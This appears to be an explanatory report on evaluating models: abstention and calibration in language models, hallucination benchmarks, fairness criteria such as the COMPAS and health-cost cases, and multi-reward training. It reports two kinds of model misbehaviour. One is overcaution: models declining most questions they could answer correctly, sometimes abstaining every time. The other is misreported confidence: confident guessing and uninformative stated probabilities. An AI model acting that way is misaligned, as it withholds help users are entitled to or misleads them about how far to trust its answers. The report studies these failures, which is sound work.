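$$c\,(a - t)$$

A negative difference means that $a$ is below $t$. The models became more cautious, but when the rule was to give only answers that were at least 75% likely to be right, fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right, and at the 90% threshold fewer than 90% were.

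### Do models follow the stated rule?

More abstention need not mean that a model is comparing its confidence with the threshold. It could simply be reacting to a prompt that mentions abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two explanations in 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They came from four model families, each at three stages of its later training. Moon gave them trivia questions with the rule from the *Nature* paper, and in half the conditions added one more line, telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average shares of questions on which the models abstained:

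| Stated threshold | Rule alone | Rule plus "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. A higher threshold also made models abstain slightly less without the line, when they had plenty of room to abstain more. The lack of room at a 93% abstention rate therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the result.

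Abstention depended more on the wording of the instruction than on the threshold. Stating a 75% threshold as a 3-point penalty led to 24% abstention, while a plain invitation to say "I don't know", with no threshold, led to 55%.

Some decisions were also inconsistent with any fixed degree of confidence. A model that declines a question at a 50% confidence threshold should also decline it at 90%. Across five thresholds, Moon found such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst model. This design can't rule out that the stated threshold itself changed a model's confidence.

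Moon tested whether the models understood the rule but did not know how likely they were to be right. Each model was shown its own answer, told the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means switching between abstaining and answering exactly at the threshold and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.04. It rose to 0.18 when the question and answer were removed, leaving only the numbers. The models therefore had some ability to compare two numbers but hardly used it when shown their own answer. Two of the four model families partly ignored the probability they were given and relied on their own estimate, so their results are harder to interpret.

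These results don't transfer directly to the strongest models, since the four in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose. Size alone does not seem to explain the difference, at least in the range Moon could test. In eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, the same increase in the threshold changed abstention by between −0.6 and +4.8 percentage points when the extra line was present.

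The proposal still works for grading. A stated penalty keeps a benchmark from rewarding wild guesses even if today's models don't understand it, and it gives developers who want a good score a reason to train models that do. But stating the penalty in the prompt doesn't make existing models honest. Moon's results also show that the abstention rate alone is not enough to check compliance. An evaluator who looked only at the 91% abstention rate would conclude that the models were being careful, when most of them would have abstained about as much at any threshold.

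Training can partly teach a model to follow the rule. Moon trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Another version, trained at four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when Moon added a line asking for a reply of a few words, this version went back to answering 93% of questions at the 75% threshold. It had learned to respond to the threshold only in prompts very close to those used in training.

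### Rewarding honest confidence

Many developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is, so a guess earns the same reward whether the model presents it as certain or as a guess.

This reward also favours giving the same answer every time. Suppose a model accurately assigns one answer a 60% chance of being right and the only alternative 40%. If it gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, it will be right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 60% of the time. Training on correctness therefore pushes the probability of giving the first answer towards 100%, and a user can no longer judge the model's uncertainty from how much its answers vary.

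Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. In Moon's models, the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by 9 percentage points during that stage of training, while accuracy barely changed. Adjusting the temperature, a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, restored calibration to about its earlier level. The models still assigned higher probabilities to better answers, but exaggerated the differences.

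Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put honest confidence into the reward itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual point for being right:

$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is now 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

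$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Stating $q = p$ makes the second term zero, since the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model maximizes this reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly, with no trade-off between the two.

The formula contains the earlier scoring rules as special cases. An answer given with 100% confidence earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, which is the same as grading with a penalty of 1. An answer given with zero confidence earns 0 either way, the same as abstaining. For the 30% guess about the bridge, stating 100% confidence gives an expected reward of −0.4, while stating the actual 30% gives 0.09.

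Not every proper rule would work. If log loss replaced the Brier score, the honest 30% guess would have an expected reward of about −0.31. The model could earn more by giving an answer it knows is wrong with a confidence of zero, for a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues prove their result for proper rules with a bounded penalty, and the penalty under log loss is unbounded.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the error was 0.37 after ordinary training on correctness and 0.03 with the Brier term. On mathematics, the errors were 0.26 and 0.10, respectively. Accuracy was about the same under both rewards. On kinds of questions not used in training,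 ordinary training made calibration worse than it was before training, while the new reward improved it.

This is an easy way to repair calibration that correctness rewards had degraded. However, a low calibration error doesn't by itself make a model's confidence informative. Moon tried a different method on OLMo 3, training it directly to state calibrated estimates of its chance of being right, and two of the three resulting models stated 29% for nearly every answer. If 29% of the answers are right, a constant 29% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ones to trust. The same method worked better on another model, so training confidence doesn't always cause this failure.

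### How often current models guess

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched a benchmark that penalises guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. On the main score, a model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets zero for abstaining. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

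The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", whose name is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a fully right one, not what share of its answers are false. For the SimpleQA figures above, the rate would be 99% for o4-mini and 33% for GPT-5-mini.

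These results are from October and November 2026. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra accompanies Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and most of the others come from the firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
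| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The range shows that large language models need not guess frequently. Part of the variation may come from the different effort settings, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was nearly three times as high at high effort as at medium.

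A model can have a high hallucination rate and still have extensive knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with a main score of 67, having answered 79% of the questions correctly. The 12-point difference implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly. Those wrong answers make up roughly 57% of the 21% it did not get right, and this share is its hallucination rate. It leads because it answers so many questions correctly, even though it guesses on most of the others.

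The hallucination rate and the main score can favour opposite behaviour. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in its answer to each of 100 questions. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the threshold for answering is 50%, so the model should answer them all. It will get about 60 right and 40 wrong, for a main score of about 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. If it declines them all, both figures are zero, so a reader who ranks models by lowest hallucination rate would choose the model that declines every question, despite its lower main score.

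Guessing can fall without a loss of knowledge, though. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, and that accuracy had not fallen. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not directly comparable, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Private questions give almost the same results as the published ones, with a correlation of 0.99 across 86 models, so developers do not appear to have trained their models on the published answers.

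OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra are much lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the launch announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. Neither figure contradicts the 51%, because the tests differ and the denominators may differ too. A model that answers 96 of 100 questions correctly, gets two wrong and declines two has an error rate of 2% over all questions, but a hallucination rate of 50% by Artificial Analysis's definition.

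### The cost of declining too often

A model can avoid every false statement by never answering. On the AA-Omniscience page, LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, but it is a tiny model that can't store much factual information compared with the leading models. Its abstentions are of little use to someone who needs an answer.

A crude instruction to abstain can lose many correct answers. When Moon gave the final version of OLMo 3 the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, the model declined 483 of 500 questions. When Moon told it to answer every question, it got 32% of those 483 right, or about 155. Declining all 483 was better than answering them all, since most of the answers were wrong, but a model that could identify its reliable answers could have given many of the correct ones.

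For comparison, Moon had a program decide when to abstain, instead of the models. The program asked the model, in a separate conversation, whether its answer was correct. It then used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and passed the answer on only if that probability exceeded the threshold. At a 50% threshold, the program answered 46% of questions on average and was right on 71% of those. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7% and were right on 82% of those. Although the program was less accurate, its advantage over always abstaining was nearly four times as large because it gave many more correct answers.

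Strict thresholds make excessive caution hard to see in the scores. If abstentions earn 0.9, a program that never answers scores 0.9. In the same experiment, a perfect judge that let through every right answer and withheld every wrong one would have averaged 0.947, so the difference between a useless system and the best possible use of the models' knowledge is less than 0.05. On the scale with negative marks, the same difference is 0.47, so a benchmark with a high threshold should report its results on that scale.

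A strict threshold causes a related problem in training, because it leaves few examples in which answering is right. In Moon's training data for the 90% threshold, answering was correct behaviour on only 3.3% of questions. The trained model then declined to give about 95% of the answers that were right and that the program's estimate put above 75%. Che and colleagues, whom Moon cites, found that reinforcement learning with abstention as an option can lead a model to abstain every time.

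How cautious a language model should be depends on its use. Artificial Analysis pointed out at the benchmark's launch that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming, where the user can run the code to check it, but that a model should not invent facts. Different uses need different thresholds for answering, as with the office light and the self-driving car, so a single threshold set in training will be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

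A stated confidence would let users set their own thresholds, as Jeffrey proposed for scientific findings, but only if the number stays reliable when the questions change. Moon set up the external program with questions from one trivia collection, then used it on another collection about people and things of varying fame. At the 75% threshold, it answered 29% of the new questions and scored worse than it would have by declining them all.

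## Unequal errors and mistaken targets

A model that answers 95% of cases correctly could be right for 99% of people in a group that makes up 90% of the population and for only 59% of everyone else, since $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.59 = 0.95$. On a yes-or-no question, random guessing would work almost as well for the smaller group. A second model that is right for 94% of each group would rank lower on an accuracy leaderboard, though many people would prefer it.

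A good average score can also hide a badly chosen target. If the recorded answers poorly reflect what users care about, a model can predict those answers equally well for everyone and still do harm.

### Alternatives to the average

The most direct alternative is to judge a model by the loss of its worst-off group:

$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}[\,\ell \mid G=g\,]$$

where $G$ is the group a person belongs to. Under zero-one loss, this is 0.41 for the 95% model and 0.06 for the 94% model. Used alone, the formula has an odd consequence. A model that is wrong for 40% of everybody would rank above the 95% model, though it would help the smaller group only slightly and be far worse for the other nine-tenths.

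Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, describe a compromise that adds the standard deviation of the groups' losses to the ordinary average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_G\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid G]\big)}$$

The 95% model then scores $0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17$, the 94% model scores 0.06, and the model with a 40% error rate for everyone scores 0.40.

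Both formulas require a record of everyone's group, which a hospital may not have. The average of the worst cases does not. This is the conditional value-at-risk used in finance. For continuous losses,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \mathbb{E}[\,\ell \mid \ell \ge Q_\beta\,]$$

where $Q_\beta$ is the loss that a share $\beta$ of cases fall below. On training data, engineers can average the $k$ largest losses. Setting $k$ to the number of examples gives the ordinary mean, and setting it to 1 gives the single worst loss. Suppose one model has a log loss of 0.1 on nine patients and 2.1 on a tenth, while another has a loss of 0.4 on all ten. The first has the better mean (0.3 against 0.4), but the second has the better average over the two worst cases (0.4 against 1.1).

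The average loss on the worst tenth of cases is at least as high as the average loss of any group that makes up a tenth or more of the population. Reducing it therefore lowers the limit on the average loss of every such group, including groups that nobody thought to record. However, some of the largest losses come from mislabelled examples, and this criterion would focus training on fitting them.

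Two related criteria also give more weight to large losses. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest expected loss over a set of populations close to the training population. The tilted risk is $\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma \ell}]$, where a larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the worst cases.

### When the alternatives collapse into accuracy

Under zero-one loss, most of these alternatives make no difference. Matthew Holland calls the problem criterion collapse in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*. Every loss is either 0 or 1, so the error rate $\varepsilon$ fixes the whole distribution of losses. The average over the worst tenth of cases is $\varepsilon/0.1$, up to a maximum of 1, which gives 0.5 for the 95% model and 0.6 for the 94% model. The tilted risk becomes

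$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\big(1+\varepsilon(e^{\gamma}-1)\big)$$

which also rises with $\varepsilon$. A model with the lowest error rate is therefore optimal under both criteria, however unevenly its errors fall.

Other researchers had already proved this for conditional value-at-risk and a common form of DRO. Holland extended it to quantiles of the loss and to a broad family of criteria that includes the tilted risk. The loss of the worst-off group does not collapse in this way, because it depends on both the losses and who suffered them.

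Under a smoother training loss such as log loss, collapse depends on the model. If a classifier can represent any function, minimising the tilted risk still leads to the lowest possible error rate, because the classifier can choose its output for each input separately and the best output favours the more likely class. Conditional value-at-risk is an exception to this theorem, since it ignores differences among the smaller losses.

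A less flexible model can avoid collapse, but the result may not be welcome. Holland gives an example with just two available classifiers, which works out as follows if 10% of cases are outliers:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on ordinary cases (90%) | 0.13 (right) | 2.13 (wrong) |
| Log loss on outliers (10%) | 4.02 (wrong) | 0.02 (right) |
| Mean loss | 0.52 | 1.92 |
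| Average over the worst tenth | 4.02 | 2.13 |

Judging by the worst tenth favours classifier B, which is wrong nine times out of ten.

Developers can also bring accuracy back as the standard when they choose settings. Holland trained neural networks on four image collections with several criteria, picking the settings for each by accuracy on held-out images. For the tilted risk, the best setting was always $\gamma = 0$, which reduces it to the ordinary average loss. A developer who wants to train for the worst cases but selects settings by accuracy may therefore end up with a model trained on the average loss they were trying to avoid.

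### Equal error rates and equal predictive value

A group's error rate combines two kinds of mistake, and disagreements about fairness are often about which kind to compare. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. It reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were about equally likely to reoffend.

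Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how they could be. ProPublica wanted equal error rates. That requires the same false-positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags) and the same miss rate (the share of reoffenders whom it does not flag) in each group. Northpointe wanted equal predictive value, which means that the same share of flagged people reoffend in each group. If $p$ is a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend, then

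$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate, PPV the predictive value and FNR the miss rate. To derive it, note that correctly flagged reoffenders make up a share $p(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ of the group. Multiplying by $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ gives the share that the score flags wrongly, and dividing by $1-p$ turns this into a share of non-reoffenders.

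Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%, and a score with a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to get one. If a flag adds six months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in group A serve an average of 1.2 extra months, compared with 0.3 in group B.

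The identity implies that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score that correctly flags anyone cannot have equal predictive values, equal miss rates and equal false-positive rates across them. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores. These limits are arithmetic, so they apply to a judge's intuitive predictions as much as to an algorithm's.

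The gap in false-positive rates does not have to be large. With a predictive value of 0.95 and a miss rate of 0.05 in both groups, the false-positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. The result also does not settle which criterion should give way. Keeping the predictive value at 0.8 while lowering group A's false-positive rate to 5% would raise its miss rate from 20% to 80%. Raising group B's false-positive rate to 20% would make the error rates equal, but only half the flags in group B would then be correct. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova calculated that equalising false-positive rates at a fixed predictive value would raise the miss rate for Black defendants to about 70%. But if the predictive values can differ even slightly, the range of possible error rates becomes quite wide.

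The identity also does not explain every difference in the COMPAS data. The recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge. The base rates are also uncertain, because the data record new arrests, not new crimes. American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in the national figures that Chouldechova cites. If the police catch offenders at different rates in the two groups, the calculated error rates are wrong.

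### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Chouldechova's result concerns a conflict between two standards of fairness. The usual argument that fairness conflicts with accuracy is simpler. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all available models and $\mathcal{F}$ contains only those that meet some fairness requirement, then

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{F}} R(h)\ \ge\ \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R(h)$$

because the best model in a smaller set cannot beat the best in the larger one. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, collects statements of this trade-off from Google, DARPA and academics in several fields. The inequality is true, but the difference between the two sides can be zero, as it is when one of several equally accurate models is also fair. The size of the cost has to come from data.

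Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in four settings. Three came from projects with governments: mental health outreach for people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, and support for students likely to drop out of school in El Salvador. The fourth used public data on classroom projects seeking donations. Each organisation could help only a limited number of people or projects, such as 500 people in Kansas, so the researchers measured accuracy as the share of those selected who turned out to need help. Their standard of fairness was equal recall, meaning the model should reach the same share of those in need in each group.

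Without correction, recall in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. Rodolfa and colleagues then changed how many people the program would select from each group and tested the result on later records. Recall became much more equal, and accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84. Such p-values cannot prove that no accuracy was lost, so the small size of the changes is better evidence that any loss was small.

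A hypothetical example may help explain why accuracy fell so little. Suppose a program with 500 places replaces 30 people who each have a 52% chance of needing help with 30 people from an underserved group who each have a 48% chance. On average, 14.4 of the people added would need help, compared with 15.6 of those removed. The program would therefore reach 1.2 fewer people in need, a loss of 0.24 percentage points of accuracy. Such swaps reduce accuracy only slightly when the people just above and just below the cut-off have similar chances of needing help.

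Rodolfa and colleagues expect fairness to reduce accuracy more where this does not hold. If a program has places for many more people, its cut-off lies further down the list, where a smaller share of people are in need and the program may have to swap more people to equalise recall. Accuracy may also fall more if the available data predict need much less well for one group, or if the program uses another standard of fairness or considers several groups at once. Their four cases refute the assumption that fairness always greatly reduces accuracy, but they all involve handing out scarce help, and the result may not hold for decisions such as bail.

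De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, explain more broadly that developers who explore every way of building a system find better combinations of fairness and performance than they would expect from any single model. This is plausible if they also vary the rule for selecting people. In the detailed Kansas analysis, every uncorrected model had a significant disparity, so choosing among the models would not have been enough to avoid one.

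Fairness standards defined by error rates can conflict with accuracy. In the example of two groups, raising group B's false-positive rate to 20% makes the error rates equal but adds 120 mistakes. This is a counterexample to Cofone's argument that several fairness standards cannot conflict with accuracy because they are defined by error rates. Cofone's stronger argument is that accuracy is always measured against a chosen target, which may contain the bias a fairness requirement is meant to correct.

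### Predicting spending instead of need

The best-known case comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped decide which patients would get extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need.

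Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the program automatically. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. In the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active conditions but only 12% higher costs. They went to emergency departments more often and had fewer outpatient visits. Because they had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

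According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), models of this kind predict costs equally well for Black and white patients. Comparing errors in predicted cost would therefore not have exposed the bias, which appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

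*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* was written for models that predict hospital readmissions. It uses this case to explain label bias, the use of a biased stand-in for the ideal target. Users of the checklist have to ask whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

### How a better score can make matters worse

When the target is biased, giving a model more information can improve its test score while making its decisions worse. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have equal numbers of frequent and occasional offenders. In the heavily policed one, police arrest 80% of frequent offenders and 40% of occasional ones each year. In the other, they arrest 40% and 10%. These are the chances for someone whom the police arrested last year, if each type's chance of arrest is the same every year:

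| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Is a frequent offender | 67% | 80% |
| Will be arrested again this year | 67% | 34% |

A model that uses past arrests and neighbourhood will predict new arrests better than one that uses past arrests alone. But if two people have the same number of past arrests, it will rate the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood as the greater risk, even though that person is less likely to be a frequent offender. The simpler model gives both people the same score, which is closer to the truth.

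Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general version. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $\hat y_X$ the best prediction of the proxy from some information $X$, and $\hat y_{XZ}$ the best prediction of the proxy after adding further information $Z$. Rearranging their theorem slightly, the change in squared error on the true outcome is

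$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat y_{XZ}\mid X)\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_{XZ},Y\mid X)\big]$$

The variance measures how far the new information moves the predictions, and the covariance measures whether it moves them towards the truth. If the target is the true outcome, the covariance equals the variance, so extra information never makes the predictions worse. Extra information is also generally safe when the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise. If the covariance is zero or negative, any new information that changes the predictions makes them worse.

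Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the health data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 variables, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Choosing patients with the smaller model would have enrolled more of these high-need patients, and more Black patients, however many places the program had.

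In this case, dropping information made the selections both more accurate about need and more equal. A critic who measured accuracy by cost could still have said the change sacrificed accuracy for fairness, which supports Cofone's stronger argument. But a fairness requirement can still reduce accuracy when the target is right.

Developers often can't check whether they are in this situation, because they never observe the true outcome. In a second test on 25,918 felony cases, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate who went on to commit crimes. Whether adding the neighbourhood helped depended on how they assumed it was related to crime, and they could not test that assumption with the arrest data.

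### Choosing a target

When several candidate targets are available, developers can compare them before building a full model. The 2025 study of biased health data proposes a measure called AEquity for doing this. The study used a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, which was 3% of the available data. It labelled the patients by total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and calculated AEquity for each group under each label. It reports that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased target. But the method can only compare recorded outcomes, so it would not have helped with the felony cases.

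Comparing targets also can't show what the organisation is trying to achieve. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, suggests that the health system in the health care case may have wanted to cut spending and not minded whose health improved. Cost would then have been the right target for its purpose, and the objection would be to the purpose. De Unánue and Sobrino conclude that choosing the objective is a political decision that belongs to the people with a stake in it, not to technicians. They also want organisations to judge a model by comparing its effects with those of current practice, which would at least show whether patients were better off.

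Even health need is a stand-in for how much a patient would benefit from extra care. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients will benefit most, but some may be too ill for the care to help, while others with fewer conditions might avoid a crisis. The benefit is the difference between what happens to a patient with the program and what would have happened without it, and no medical record contains both. To estimate it, a hospital would need to compare similar patients inside and outside the program, ideally by assigning some places at random.

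## Training and judging models by several criteria

Once an organisation has decided what to measure, it often finds that several measurements matter. The simplest way to train for all of them is to give each a weight and add them up. To make a classifier fairer, for example, developers often minimise

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness}$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of extra error they will accept to remove one unit of unfairness. Other methods keep the criteria apart for longer, by scoring them separately during training, by adjusting the finished model, or by training several models and letting people choose.

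### Weighted sums

A weighted sum can rule out a sensible compromise whatever the weights are. If three driving policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety, one of the two extreme policies always has a higher weighted sum than the balanced one. Alternating between the extremes also gives a better average than the balanced policy, but that doesn't help when every trip has to be tolerable.

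Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested weighted sums on Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine can fetch a small treasure nearby or a larger one further away, and loses a point for each step. Their version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, one for each treasure. They trained a learner with 11 weightings, from all the weight on time to all of it on treasure, and it ended up with only the nearest and farthest treasures.

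After discounting, the nearest treasure scores (1, −1) for value and time, the farthest scores (18.61, −8.64), and one in between scores (13.71, −8.33). No weighting of value and time makes the one in between the best of the three, because it beats the nearest only if value gets more than 37% of the weight, and the farthest beats it whenever value gets more than 6%.

One alternative is the Chebyshev method, which picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, the largest shortfall is $0.5 \times 6 = 3$ for the balanced driving policy and $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ for each extreme one, so the method picks the balanced policy. But in Deep-Sea Treasure, it found only three of the ten solutions. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a list of undominated options instead of merging the scores, found nine.

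Weighted sums are not always the worst choice. In a larger test with three objectives, they did better than the Chebyshev method, though 64 weightings produced no more than 14 solutions. Shah and Jeewa could not run Pareto Q-learning on this test because it has to store separate values for every combination of state and action. How much weighted sums miss depends on the shape of the Pareto front, which developers usually don't know in advance.

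### When adding rewards erases differences

Developers of language models often add up several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. Many then train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and the algorithm compares them. If answer $j$ has a total reward of $r_j$, its training signal, called the advantage, is

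$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, published in January, found that this calculation discards information when $r$ is a sum. Take two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap between the answers is twice as large, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages are the same:

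| Total rewards | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.414 | −0.707, 0.707 | −1.414, 1.414 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 |

Under GRPO, an answer that is both correct and short gets no more credit, when compared with a complete failure, than an answer that is only correct. GDPO fixes this by calculating an advantage for each reward separately and then adding the advantages. It also rescales the sums over the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the signal larger.

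Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also separate the first two rows. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a small model learning to use software tools, the model never learned the required output format. With GDPO, the same model got the format right 80.7% of the time and had an accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 76.3% and 30.2% with GRPO.

They also trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. Before training, it solved 29.8% of the problems from AIME, an American competition, but 91.5% of its answers were too long. GRPO cut the share of overlong answers to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO cut that share to 6.5% with an accuracy of 29.4%, so nearly all of the accuracy lost with GRPO was avoidable. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a model that generates images, where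 training on either of two rewards made the other worse, while GDPO improved both.

Separate advantages do not settle how much each reward should count, however. Suppose a model writes four answers, of which the first two are correct and the last three have the right format:

| Answer | Correct | Right format | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | −0.5 | −0.63 |
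| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 1.37 |
| 3 and 4 | No | Yes | −0.5 | −0.37 |

GRPO gives the same advantage to a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format. GDPO gives the wrong answer a higher advantage, although the two rewards have equal weights, because format failures are rarer than wrong answers in this group and so produce a larger negative advantage.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, criticise GDPO for this kind of result. They multiply each reward's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the average reward as a share of its maximum and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. If 95% of the model's answers across the batch are in the right format and 40% are correct, then with $\gamma = 1$ the weights are 0.05 for format and 0.6 for correctness, and a correct answer in the wrong format scores far higher than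 a wrong answer in the right format. In their mathematics experiments, models trained with this method answered correctly more often than those trained with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. Each comparison used a single training run, so some of the differences may be chance.

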